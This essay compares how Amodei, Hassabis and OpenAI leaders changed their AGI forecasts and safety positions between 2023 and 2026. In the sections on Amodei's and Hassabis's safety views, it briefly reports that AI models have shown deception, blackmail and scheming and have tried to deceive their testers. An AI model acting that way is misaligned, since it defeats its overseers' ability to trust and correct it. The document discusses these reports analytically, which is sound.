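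Critics think the changes in how OpenAI talks about AGI are convenient for the company. Siegler argues that Brockman was treating AGI as a marketing term and saw no downside in doing so. Walsh agreed with Altman that it was an irrelevant marketing term, but said OpenAI needed to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. At the time, the company was preparing to go public at a valuation of more than $852 billion. A less demanding definition would make it easier for OpenAI to claim success, and it could answer anyone who disagreed by calling the term meaningless.

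Others reply that nobody could have used the early definitions to settle any dispute. Some who say this have no AI company to promote. Melanie Mitchell, who studies intelligence in people and machines at the Santa Fe Institute, told Science Friday she was not fond of the term "because it is so ill-defined". She also questioned the assumption that humans have general intelligence. Togelius (2025), who wrote the book *Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that AGI cannot be defined. If it means solving every possible problem within a fixed time, a mathematical result known as the No Free Lunch theorem rules it out, and nobody knows how to describe the full set of possible problems.

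The timing of OpenAI's statements only partly fits the charge. In January 2025, when reaching AGI would have freed OpenAI from obligations to Microsoft, Altman denied having built it. But the contract's profit test was still in force, so claiming AGI would have gained him little and might have started a dispute. Brockman made his claim about four months after the clause ended, when it could no longer cause trouble with Microsoft but could still attract attention and investors. Astra was also much stronger than any model OpenAI had in January 2025, which would explain the change without a strategic motive.

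The vagueness of the definition explains why Altman grew more impatient when he did. A loose definition is adequate while every system falls far short of it. Nobody needed to know exactly what "most economically valuable work" meant to see that GPT-2 could not do it. The missing details began to matter only as models came close to meeting the definition. This supports the reason Altman gave in 2025, that progress was making AGI harder to define.

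Vagueness is a reason to replace a definition or to stop making claims that depend on it. Altman tried to replace the definition of AGI with his five levels. At a briefing in September 2026, Brockman called AGI fuzzy but announced its arrival without defining it more precisely. OpenAI could have chosen a list of tasks and a passing score before it trained Astra, and then published the result. Legg had described such a procedure to Patel in 2023, three years before anyone at OpenAI said the AGI era had begun.

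## Dario Amodei on powerful AI, 2023 to 2026

Amodei gave a written definition of "powerful AI" in October 2024 and has kept to it since, which makes his forecasts easier to compare with one another than Altman's. A forecast he made in 2023 used a lower threshold, but critics have compared it with the later ones as if they all described the same thing.

### The forecasts in order

In August 2023 Patel asked Amodei when AI would be "kind of human level". Amodei said it depended on the threshold. He thought a model that seemed like a generally well-educated person over an hour's conversation could arrive in two or three years, unless a company, the industry or a government slowed development for safety.

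He added that such a model might not threaten humanity's existence, take over most AI research or seriously change the economy. Patel asked how a model could pass for an educated person and still not replace one at work. Amodei answered that to speed up AI research, a model has to help the thousand or so experts who are best at it, and being better than the average person may not be enough. He also said that companies take time to fit a chatbot into their work, even when it can do the job.

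Fourteen months later, Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) set out the higher threshold. Powerful AI is a model with these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing.
- It can do whatever a person working remotely can do through text, sound, video, a mouse, a keyboard and the internet, and does it better than the most capable people.
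- It can go off and work by itself on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when it needs to.
- It has no body, but can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- Its developer can run millions of copies on the computers that trained it, each working roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.
- The copies can work on separate tasks or together.

Amodei wrote only that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" and that there were ways it could take much longer. He did not give a most likely date. In November 2024 he told Fridman that extending the recent trend by eye led to 2026 or 2027, but that he did not fully believe the straight line and thought a mild delay most likely. Summaries lose some of this detail. For example, Lockwood's online list of AI predictions records the same dates as a forecast of "superintelligence", which many readers will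 take to mean something well beyond Amodei's definition.

Amodei first put a figure on his confidence in March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He said he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that models would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields and do any remote work in two, three or maybe four years. He expected people to laugh at him for ten years if the technology stalled instead.

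In the February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei gave several estimates that don't quite agree. Half an hour after giving a 90% chance of a country of geniuses within ten years, he raised the figure to "99%, 95%". Patel also asked when he would have no preference between an AI and a human video editor who had each worked for him for six months. Amodei said that the country of geniuses would be able to do this, and that he had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to two years, or maybe one to three.

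| Date | Threshold | Implied date | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Seems like an educated person for an hour | August 2025 to August 2026 | "Could", and only without a slowdown for safety |
| October 2024 | Powerful AI | 2026 at the earliest | Could take much longer |
| November 2024 | Powerful AI | 2026 or 2027 | If the trend held; mild delay likelier |
| February 2025 | Country of geniuses | 2026 or 2027 | "Possibly"; almost certainly by 2030 |
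| March 2025 | Nobel level in many fields, any remote work | March 2027 to March 2029 | 70–80% |
| January 2026 | Powerful AI | January 2027 to January 2028 at the earliest | Could be considerably further away |
| February 2026 | Country of geniuses | February 2027 to February 2029 | About 50%; at least 90% within ten years |
| June 2026 | Powerful AI | June 2027 to June 2028 | Likely, if scaling laws hold that long |

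The January 2026 entry comes from Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), an essay on risks that repeats the 2024 definition in full. The last entry comes from his *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). Scaling laws are the observed pattern of models improving predictably as developers use more computing power and data.

### Did he postpone his date?

Around April 2025, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum accused Amodei of moving his date. The critic wrote that in August 2023 Amodei had promised something that sounded a lot like AGI in two to three years, and that 20 months later he was still saying two to three years. The critic compared this with Musk's yearly assurances that fully self-driving cars were a year away. If Amodei's two forecasts were about the same thing, his drift would be one, meaning that his predicted date moved a year later for each year that passed.

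Another member, Fenwick, replied by quoting the 2023 transcript next to Amodei's statement of February 2025. Fenwick argued that a model that talks like an educated person and a country of geniuses are different ideas, so they can have different dates. The critic answered that a well-educated human and a highly intelligent person sounded about the same, and that Amodei had never explained the difference.

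Fenwick was right about this. Amodei had already explained the difference twice, in the 2023 interview and in the 2024 definition. The 2023 explanation matters more because he had no missed deadline to excuse then. The 2023 forecast also seems to have come true. In 2026 Patel told Amodei that the forecast had been right, but admitted that he felt unsatisfied because he had expected such a system to automate large parts of white-collar work. The critic seems to have expected the same.

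One passage in the 2023 interview would have helped the critic, though. About three minutes before the answer that Fenwick quoted, Amodei listed several harder thresholds, including AI taking over research from humans and AI doing what the average person does economically. He said they would have different dates but that he suspected "they will all come within a few years". This forecast is about something closer to powerful AI, and it is bolder than the one people usually quote. But it is too vague to calculate a drift from, because a few years after August 2023 could easily mean 2026 or 2027, which is what he was saying in late 2024.

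The valid comparison is between his forecasts of powerful AI, but the drift depends on which two a historian picks. The middle of his range moved from about the start of 2027 in November 2024 to about February 2028 in February 2026. That is a drift of about 0.9 years for each year that passed, nearly as bad as the critic said. But the middle of his range was already March 2028 in March 2025, and measured from then, the drift is about zero.

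A one-year gap between two of Amodei's forecasts is too small to show that he changed his mind. In February 2025 his written forecast for powerful AI was 2026 or 2027, and in March he told an audience two to four years, which is more than a year later. His view probably didn't shift by a year in one month. More likely, he rounds differently when he speaks, or he gave a hopeful date in one statement and a safe one in the other.

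His stated confidence appears to have fallen. He went from "almost certainly" by 2030 to at least 90% by 2036, and from 70–80% by March 2029 at the latest to about even odds by February 2029 at the latest. But in the 2026 interview he also claimed "very high conviction" that AI would get there within a few years, and he had warned Patel that he was deliberately making weaker claims than he believed. So he may have pushed his forecast back by up to about a year since late 2024, but the record doesn't prove it.

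The earliest date the 2024 essay gave for powerful AI is about to pass. AI has already met one part of the definition by proving unsolved theorems. But Amodei said in February 2026 that the country of geniuses plainly did not exist yet, and that everyone in Washington would know if it did. In June he still thought it needed another year or two of scaling. If he says the same in late 2027, the critic will have a much stronger case.

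### His memory of what he predicted

In early 2026, Amodei twice described the timing in his 2024 essay, and got it slightly wrong in different ways. *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, says that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, as he had written in the earlier essay. But the earlier essay, from October 2024, gave the date "as early as 2026". That was about one to two years away at the time, whereas one to two years from January 2026 is 2027 or 2028. A reader who trusts the later essay would think his estimate had not changed, when the earliest date had moved by up to a year.

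A few weeks later he told Patel, "I said we'll get that in 2026, maybe 2027." He kept the year but dropped the caution, saying "we'll get" instead of "could come as early as". He also added 2027, which was not in the essay's sentence about timing. Patel may have prompted the addition, because he had just read out Anthropic's official forecast of late 2026 or early 2027, and Amodei was explaining where its description of the technology came from. Amodei may also have been thinking of his conversation with Fridman, where he gave both years. He then said he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two, so he was not trying to make the old forecast sound certain.

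His dating of the code forecast has a similar problem. He placed it eight or nine months before February 2026, in May or June 2025, but the forecast he described matches what he told the Council on Foreign Relations on March 10, 2025, eleven months before. He may have repeated it in the spring, but if he first made it in March, his dating moves its deadline two or three months later.

There is also some doubt about whether AI has progressed as he expected. He told Patel in February 2026 that it roughly had. But CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026) links to a clip from a September television interview, and the clip's title has him saying that he "didn't appreciate" how fast AI would progress. A clip's title is weak evidence of his wording. If he did say it, he may have meant the months since February, or he may have been describing how the speed feels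 to a different audience. Anyone using either remark should watch the September interview first.

### Scoring the forecast about code

In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months (June to September 2025) and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months. When he recalled the forecast for Patel, four weeks before the twelve-month deadline, he mentioned only the 90% prediction.

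The original forecast also lacked the limit "at least at some places" that he added when he spoke to Patel. He had spoken of a world in which AI writes 90% of the code, and nobody has shown that AI was writing that much of the world's code by September 2025. His own remarks to Patel suggest that it wasn't. He explained that large companies adopt Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, many months later than start-ups do, because lawyers and security staff have to approve it and managers have to explain it to thousands of developers.

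Even at Anthropic the figures are hard to reconcile. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January that AI did 90% of the programming for the company's products. In June Semafor reported that Anthropic said its model Claude wrote 80% of the company's code. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September…* (2026) cited Anthropic's October securities filing, which put Claude's share of code contributions in September at over 90%. Anthropic is unlikely to have used AI less in June than in January, so the three figures probably count different things, such as lines typed, lines that survive review or contributions to the shared code. The filing is the most reliable source because false statements to investors carry legal penalties, but it covers a month a full year after the forecast's deadline.

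The transcript partly supports Amodei's complaint that people mistook the forecast for one about jobs. In March 2025 he said that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, make the overall design decisions and judge whether a design was secure, and that this would make them more productive. But he also said that AI would eventually take over all these tasks, which he called "little islands". People were right to hear a warning about jobs, but they missed that it applied to a later stage.

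To clear this up, he gave Patel a scale, on which each step is much harder than the one before.

| Step on Amodei's scale | When he expected it | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of lines | June to September 2025 | Met at Anthropic, by September 2026 at the latest; not shown for the world |
| AI writes all lines | March 2026, as a possibility | Missed, even at Anthropic |
| AI does 90% of engineers' whole tasks | No separate date | No public measure |
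| AI does all of today's whole tasks | February 2027 to February 2028 | Not yet due |
| 90% less demand for engineers | No date | Cannot be scored |

A whole task includes setting up the computers, testing the result and writing the memos. When Patel asked whether it also included setting technical direction and understanding the context of a problem, Amodei said it did. Anthropic's filing describes engineers who increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line. That fits a company somewhere between the first step and the third. The filing also reports that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though this doesn't measure how much work they finished.

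Patel had made this objection himself. He said that compilers, which translate a programmer's instructions into machine code, already write all the lines that a computer runs, and nobody counts that as replacing programmers. He also cited a study in which experienced developers felt faster with AI tools but were about 20% less productive. Amodei replied that Anthropic was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself. But he estimated that coding models were speeding up the company's work by only perhaps 15–20%, compared with 5% six months before.

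A little arithmetic shows how far this is from automating 90% of the work. Suppose that AI takes over a share *p* of all the work and does it in no time, while the rest takes as long as before. The work then goes faster by a factor of

speedup = 1 / (1 − *p*).

If *p* were 90%, everything would go ten times as fast. A speedup of 15–20% corresponds to a *p* of only about 13–17%. This is a simplification, since AI takes time and people have to check its output, but it shows why Amodei called the share of lines "a very weak criterion". He made that remark after the forecast had become famous, and had not included it when he gave the figure in March 2025.

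### Warnings about biological weapons

In the summer of 2023, Amodei made his best-known safety forecast, telling the US Senate that AI might enable large-scale biological attacks in two to three years. A week later, Patel asked him to explain. Anthropic had spent about six months with experts on such attacks, going through every step an attacker would need. Some steps could be found on Google, but others existed only as practical know-how, such as recognizing from a failed experiment that the temperature had been too low. Models mostly couldn't supply this know-how, but sometimes they could, and each generation did better. He called the risk substantial and put it at perhaps 50-50.

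Patel brought up GPT-2, which OpenAI had at first declined to release in full for fear of misuse. Amodei had helped write the announcement of that decision, and by 2023 the fear looked laughable. He answered that OpenAI had called the decision an experiment and had wanted to establish a habit of caution while nobody knew what was dangerous. He thought the evidence had become much better since. This is a fair account of a decision made under uncertainty, but it also means a harmless outcome would not have counted against him in either case.

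The deadline for Amodei's warning fell between July 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic grades its models by AI safety levels, modeled on the levels laboratories use for pathogens. At level three, a model could let an unskilled person do what now takes a doctorate in virology. Amodei said in March 2025 that this might happen within the year. In May, Anthropic applied level-three protections to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. By that cautious standard, the warning was on time. But in June 2026 Amodei wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" the ones that had already appeared, which suggests he did not think they had fully arrived.

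Cyberattack was the first danger to arrive. Amodei's June essay gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at finding security holes alarmed banks and governments. He had not predicted this to Patel in 2023. When they discussed cybersecurity, they talked about the theft of Anthropic's secrets, and he admitted that a government would succeed in stealing them if it made that a top priority.

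### Warnings about AI itself

Amodei's tone on alignment has changed less than his predicted dates for powerful AI. In 2023 he said that a model learns facts from its training text, not values, so good values would not appear just because models grew larger. Developers could train a model to behave well, he said, but nobody knew what this did inside it. He feared a model that was something like a psychopath, charming on the surface and dark inside. He put his hopes in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, which he compared to an X-ray. He thought researchers should use it to test models but never to train them, because training a model to look good on the X-ray would make the X-ray worthless.

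In a January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that AI models had shown deception, blackmail and scheming, among other things, and that this refuted the view that a model would simply do as it was told. He also rejected the opposite view, that training must produce AI that seeks power. That argument assumes a model that relentlessly pursues a single goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers had found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike characters from their training text. He worried that some of a capable model's strange behaviors would be persistent and destructive, for reasons nobody could list in advance, but he did not think catastrophe was inevitable "or even probable, from first principles". *On The Adolescence of Technology*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, who has followed Amodei's public statements closely, calls the essay "entirely consistent" with them.

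Amodei's wording on when autonomy risks will arrive barely changed between 2023 and 2026. In 2023 he expected misuse to come first and said that trouble from AI acting on its own "might not be very far behind". In June 2026 he expected biological risks soon and wrote that serious autonomy risks "may not be far behind". Neither statement gives a date, so nobody can measure how far his forecast has moved or prove it wrong.

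### Building what he warns about

Patel asked in 2023 whether Anthropic was making things worse by drawing money and attention to AI. Amodei said the downside was "not zero", but that Anthropic had not started the rush of late 2022 and had moved to the frontier only after others had. He mainly argued that safety research needs the best models. At OpenAI in 2018 he had worked on having two AIs debate while a human judged, but the method stalled because the models couldn't argue coherently enough. He also hoped that rivals would copy Anthropic's good practices, which he called a race to the top.

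He offered evidence for this in March 2025. Just before ChatGPT came out, Anthropic had decided to hold back its first Claude model, which it did for about six months at a commercial cost. It was also the first company to publish a responsible scaling policy, which requires stricter safeguards for more dangerous models, and others followed within months. "So far, fingers crossed, I think our commitments have held up pretty well," he said.

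Less than a year later, in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) lists this among the complaints in a public statement against the company that November. Dropping the commitment was a change from 2023, when Amodei told Patel that Anthropic supported decisions "not to scale as fast as we could", whether one company made them alone, several made them together or a government enforced them.

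In the February interview, Amodei had told Patel that the pressure to survive economically while keeping Anthropic's values was "just incredible". He was trying to convince Patel that coding tools really worked and had no reason to invent the pressure for that argument, so the remark is good evidence, though he didn't connect it to the pause.

Since then he and his colleagues have called more openly for a shared slowdown. In June 2026 his co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro of the Anthropic Institute wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development (Quartz, 2026). Clark told CNN that AI development was like a car with a gas pedal and no brake. In September Amodei told CBS that the speed of AI was a warning sign "that we need to slow down". CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the industry had lied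 about the risks "for too long".

The defense of this position, which Fortune (2026) attributes to experts, is that a company that stops alone only hands the lead to less careful rivals. The argument is serious, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it made the promise, so it doesn't by itself explain why the company changed its mind. By 2026 rivals were stronger and Anthropic had far more revenue to lose, and either change could explain the reversal.

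Amodei has also asked more of governments over time. In February 2026 he wanted to start with transparency rules that would require labs to publish their safety procedures and tests, and said that tougher rules might be justified later in the year if the risks became clearer. Four months later he wrote that the risks had become clearer. He proposed compulsory outside testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and wanted the government to have the power to block models that failed. He told ABC that it should be able to do so "in a narrow way", according to Good Morning America's *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse him of locking in Anthropic's lead or using fear as marketing. Whatever his motives, this is the easiest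 of his reversals to defend, because he had said in advance what would change his mind.

It also fits Amodei's discomfort with his own position. In a November 2025 CBS interview, he said that AI's future should depend less on decisions by the heads of a few companies, himself included (Rogelberg, 2025, *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'*).

His most recent promise is looser than the one Anthropic gave up. When the company's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, he promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" and to resist commercial and political pressure over safety, according to *The making of Anthropic*, on a website that collects his interviews. He did not say what would make Anthropic slow down or by how much.

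## Demis Hassabis and the steadiness of his forecast

Demis Hassabis has a reputation for staying calm about AGI. Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, called him "refreshingly measured" and quick to criticize people who hype it for business reasons. Hassabis encourages the view that his forecast has hardly changed. In April 2026 he told Harry Stebbings, host of the podcast 20VC, there was a "very good chance" of AGI within five years. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* reported that this assessment had not changed since 2010, when Legg predicted that AGI would take 20 years. "I think we're pretty much on track," Hassabis said. But three months earlier he had put AGI five to ten years away, and six months later he put it two to three years away.

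### From twenty years to two or three

Hassabis's oldest forecast is known only from later accounts. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2024 that when he and his colleagues started DeepMind in 2010, "we thought of it as a 20-year project", which implies 2030. He said the same on Google DeepMind's podcast, according to a listener's notes posted as *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind the podcast*. The nearest contemporaneous evidence is Legg's 2009 blog post, whose dates of 2025 and 2028 fall about 15 to 18 years after the founding. Rounding that up to twenty is reasonable, but a project on track for 2030 would be five years late by the earlier of Legg's dates.

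In 2022 Hassabis told Fridman he thought AI had made three or four huge leaps since 2010 and that maybe a few more were needed. At that pace, three more would have taken until sometime between 2031 and 2034, though he didn't do this calculation himself.

In 2024, Patel asked Hassabis about his forecast and mentioned Legg's date of 2028. Hassabis replied that he had no "prescribed specific numbers", that the twenty-year project was on track, and that he "wouldn't be surprised" by AGI-like systems within the next decade. The twenty-year schedule points to 2030, while the ten-year range allows any date up to early 2034. Saying he wouldn't be surprised by such systems is also a weaker claim than saying he expects them.

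Hassabis gave three different forecasts for AGI in the first seven months of 2025. In January he told Kantrowitz, "I think we're probably three to five years away." By spring he was saying five to ten years. In July Fridman said to him, "You've estimated that we'll have AGI by 2030", and Hassabis corrected this to a "sort of 50% chance" in the next five years, "so by 2030 let's say". Fridman had left out the probability, and listeners who remember only his question will think Hassabis made a firm prediction.

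Hassabis made his strangest statement at Davos in January 2026, where he shared a stage with Amodei. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, reminded him that he had given AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of the decade, and asked whether he stood by that. According to a machine transcript from the World Economic Forum, he answered that he was "still on the same kind of timeline". Later in the session he described his timelines as "like five to 10 years away", which would mean 2031 to 2036. But if AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, half of the probability falls before that range begins. He was probably repeating a familiar phrase without noticing that its dates had moved.

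Hassabis then quickly shortened his forecast. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) reports that in May he spoke of AGI in 2030, possibly sooner. In June, at Stanford's business school, he said three to five years, give or take a year at most, according to The Paper's *从"三到五年"到"两到三年"* (2026). In October he told The Wall Street Journal that he expected AGI in two to three years. Kanchwala quotes him as saying, "It's soon. I'm updating nearer and nearer."

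| Date of statement | Forecast | Implied date | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, as recalled in 2024 | "a 20-year project" | 2030 | |
| February 2024 | Unsurprised by AGI-like systems "within the next decade" | By early 2034 | |
| January 2025 | "three to five years" | January 2028 to January 2030 | Early 2029 |
| Spring 2025 | Five to ten years | Spring 2030 to spring 2035 | Late 2032 |
| July 2025 | "50% chance" in five years | 2030 | |
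| January 2026 | "five to 10 years" | January 2031 to January 2036 | Mid-2033 |
| April 2026 | "very good chance" within five years | By April 2031 | |
| June 2026 | Three to five years | June 2029 to June 2031 | Mid-2030 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | October 2028 to October 2029 | Spring 2029 |

### Which end of the range moved

About a year and a half passed between spring 2025 and October 2026. The number of years Hassabis's forecast drifted per calendar year in that period depends heavily on which part of his range a historian follows.

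| Part of the range | Spring 2025 | October 2026 | Change | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early end | Spring 2030 | October 2028 | 1.5 years earlier | −1.0 |
| Midpoint | Late 2032 | Spring 2029 | 3.5 years earlier | −2.3 |
| Late end | Spring 2035 | October 2029 | 5.5 years earlier | −3.7 |

Hassabis made the earliest date in his 2025 forecast slightly earlier and almost entirely gave up the slow scenario. Someone who remembered the forecast as "perhaps by 2030" would see only a small revision, to about 2029, while someone who remembered it as "perhaps not until 2035" would see a complete change of mind.

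Hassabis may have had two scenarios in mind all along, with the early end of his range assuming that scaling up existing methods would be enough for AGI and the late end assuming that it would take new inventions. He never said so, but it would explain why the late end moved so much more. In July 2025 he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that it was "kind of 50/50" which of the two was true, and he gave the same odds for AGI within five years.

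The starting point matters just as much. Between January 2025 and October 2026, his midpoint moved about three months later, a drift of only 0.1. Measured from the twenty-year plan, it has moved about one year over sixteen years. But since Davos, it has moved earlier by more than four years in nine months. A writer can therefore quote Hassabis accurately and show either that his forecast is steady or that it has changed sharply.

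Between January and spring 2025, the midpoint of his forecast moved almost four years later, which is too big a swing to take literally. He probably didn't become that much more pessimistic in about three months and then give even odds by 2030 that July. More likely, he used "three to five" and "five to ten" as loose descriptions of the same belief, that AGI would probably come around 2030. If so, the common view is roughly right about his central date up to early 2026. It is wrong about his uncertainty, which has shrunk from a five-year range to a one-year range.

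### What kept the forecast steady

Hassabis told Fridman that his definition of AGI was "quite a high bar". He would test a system on tens of thousands of cognitive tasks, then give a few hundred of the world's top experts a month or two to find an obvious flaw in it. This strict threshold helps explain why his dates have usually been later than Amodei's, and why an impressive new chatbot need not have changed them, since he expected such systems to remain brilliant at some things and poor at others.

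His threshold for AGI may have changed, though. At Davos he said he also included "physical AI, robotics working", which his usual definition leaves out. AI that can also run robots should take longer than AI that only thinks. Kanchwala's account of the October interview mentions only cognitive abilities. Part of the shift since January could therefore come from an easier threshold, but nobody can tell how much unless he gives a date for each version.

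Wide ranges also make a forecast look steady. Hassabis could say "five to ten years" in spring 2025 and again in January 2026 because a range that wide still sounds right nine months later. But the implied dates had moved back nine months, a drift of one month per month. He had joked to Patel about this, saying that twenty-year projects are "usually always 20 years away".

Money is a third possible explanation. At Davos, Minton Beddoes asked Amodei whether independent labs could keep going until enough revenue came in, and pointed out that Hassabis did not have this problem. Google pays for his research, so he has had less need to persuade investors that AGI is close. This may explain why he was calmer than his rivals, but not why he changed, because Google was still funding his research in October 2026.

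The last explanation is a scientist's caution. Hassabis refused to give Patel a number in 2024 and refused to give Fridman a probability of catastrophe in 2025. But a cautious person gives wide ranges, so this explanation is hard to distinguish from the second.

### What moved it in 2026

Better models are the obvious reason for the change. 24matins attributes Hassabis's new confidence partly to progress with agents, AI systems that use tools and carry out a series of steps without waiting for instructions. He described current agents as a sort of dress rehearsal for AGI.

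His list of missing abilities hardly got shorter, which counts against this explanation. In January 2025 he named reasoning, planning, long-term memory, consistency and the ability to invent scientific hypotheses. A year later he said that continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training, "has not been cracked yet" (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*). He also wanted better memory. In April, when he said AGI had a very good chance of arriving within five years, he still listed continual learning, long-term planning, memory and consistency.

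Better models could still have persuaded him that researchers would fill these gaps sooner. At Davos he said that progress could speed up if AI became able to improve itself without a human in the loop. He could see this working in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer quickly. He was less sure about the natural sciences, where testing a prediction may require an experiment, and about coming up with good questions. He said "one or two missing ingredients" might remain in those areas.

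Hassabis gave up running Google DeepMind in August 2026. By June, the midpoint of his forecast had already moved about three years earlier than it had been at Davos, nearly three-quarters of the total shift. His change of job can therefore explain only the last step, from 3–5 years to 2–3 years. Another possible explanation for that step is that OpenAI's president said in September that the AGI era had begun.

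Rivals' claims were not new, however. Stebbings mentioned "very prominent figures" who said AGI could come as early as 2026 or 2027 when he asked how close it was, according to Versolexis' *Demis Hassabis why AGI is bigger than the industrial revolution*. Amodei had been giving those years since 2024, yet Hassabis kept saying five to ten years until January 2026. If rivals did influence him, something else must have made their claims more convincing.

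The Paper also cites progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company that Hassabis runs, as a reason. The company raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 and planned its first human trial by the end of the year. But The Paper quotes nothing from Hassabis that connects this progress to his AGI forecast, and success with specialized models of proteins is weak evidence about general intelligence. The article still calls him the head of Google DeepMind, two months after he left that post.

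The most awkward evidence is Hassabis's own admission, reported by 24matins, that he was using a more urgent tone so that governments, economists and the public would take AGI more seriously. He had complained at Davos that too few professional economists were thinking about what would happen after AGI arrived. A speaker can sound more urgent without giving a false date by no longer mentioning the slow scenario. The late end of his range would then move earlier by much more than the early end, which is what happened. But the range would change in the same way if he had honestly ruled the slow scenario out. An interviewer could help distinguish these explanations by asking how likely he thinks AGI is to arrive after 2032.

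### Caution about speed

Hassabis's views on releasing AI have changed more than his forecast dates. In July 2022 he told Fridman that large language models were not ready for use at scale, because researchers did not understand them well enough. He wanted careful, controlled tests instead of experiments on the public, and preferred to build AI as a tool first. OpenAI released ChatGPT five months later, and Google followed with its own chatbot in 2023. In July 2025 he told Fridman about "relentless progress" and "relentless shipping".

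Hassabis had called the 2022 view his current position, which left him room to change it. He also came to see a benefit in chatbots, which let ordinary people try advanced AI and got governments talking about it. But in 2024 he told Patel that the techniques for analyzing models were still not sophisticated enough to show how learning to code improved a model's reasoning. When Patel asked what would make him comfortable developing a model that might rapidly improve itself, Hassabis said he would need a lot more understanding before he could even explain what the tests should be.

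Patel then asked what might make him stop training Google's next model. Hassabis imagined a system that did something its developers had explicitly told it not to do and then lied about it. Ideally, he said, they would pause and investigate. Less than a year later, he and Kantrowitz discussed how recent models had tried to deceive their testers. At Davos, Minton Beddoes asked about deception as part of a broader question about hopes and risks. Hassabis called technical safety "a very tractable problem if we have the time and space", but did not say whether Google DeepMind had ever paused over such behavior. In 2024 he didn't specify how serious the lie would have to be, so it is difficult to hold him to his answer.

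Hassabis has been more consistent about wanting extra time. At Davos he said it might be good to move at a "slightly slower pace" than even he was predicting, so that society could adjust, though this would need coordination. Amodei replied that he preferred Hassabis's timelines to his own and wished they had five to ten years. By October Hassabis no longer expected to have that much time either.

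His view of the race has also stayed much the same. When Fridman asked in 2025 how likely Google DeepMind was to win, Hassabis said winning was the wrong way to look at it and that the leading labs had a shared duty to bring AI safely into the world. In October 2026 he defined winning as helping humanity do that, according to InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026). That is easy for a competitor to say, and in 2025 he also described everyone at the lab as very competitive.

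### From the United Nations to a US-led standards body

Hassabis has long wanted countries to cooperate on AI, but his proposals have become narrower. In 2024 he told Patel that ideally there would be broad discussion and consensus at about the level of the United Nations. On Google DeepMind's podcast he favored a "CERN for AI" for the last few years before AGI, referring to the European physics laboratory that many countries run together. The listener who took notes was somewhat disappointed that Hassabis said so little about risks and safety plans.

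He proposed a CERN-like project again in 2025, but admitted that the political climate made cooperation difficult. He told Fridman that the world might need an agreement on basic standards, "at least between China and the U.S." At Davos he called minimum safety standards for releasing models "vitally needed". In July 2026 he published an essay proposing a US-led standards body to test models. Each proposal was easier to carry out than the last, since one government can set up a body much faster than the United Nations can agree on one. But a US-led body may have little influence over Chinese labs, and in 2025 he had thought China's agreement might be necessary.

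In October Hassabis told The Wall Street Journal that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". According to The Paper, he argued that governments which legislate before they understand the technology will almost certainly get the rules wrong, and that talking about risks without offering workable solutions is not enough. The same month, at a summit in Dublin, he warned that the industry was heading for a serious security incident within about two years unless governments and companies raised their safety standards. Kanchwala thought the two remarks were hard to reconcile.

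Hassabis's October remarks on regulation and his July proposal for a standards body are compatible if by "regulation" he meant detailed laws. A standards body could test models, learn which dangers are real and revise its tests every few months, while a legislature may take years to correct a bad law. On this reading, the body would give governments the understanding he found lacking in October. His position is harder to defend if the body can block a release, because it would then be a regulator in effect and could make the mistakes he fears. If it can't block releases, its tests protect the public only as long as every lab chooses to act on the results.

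In 2025 Hassabis told Fridman that research into AI's risks probably needed ten times as much effort as it was getting. If AGI was ten years away, as he once thought it might be, governments could reasonably wait for that research before writing rules. But he now expects AGI by October 2029 at the latest and sees a danger of a serious incident about a year before that, so governments that wait until they understand the technology may have no rules in place when either happens.

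## Sam Altman on timelines and danger

Sam Altman warned about AI before OpenAI existed. In early 2015, while running the start-up investor Y Combinator, he wrote in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1* (Altman, 2015), that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen, but unlikely to kill every human in the universe.

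That June he told an Airbnb conference that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, reported the line as a blunt warning, though it was surely also a joke. Altman was serious enough to add that if he were president he would commit maybe $100 billion to AI safety research, and that he had recently invested in a company doing such work. OpenAI was founded that December.

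### Short timelines and a slow takeoff

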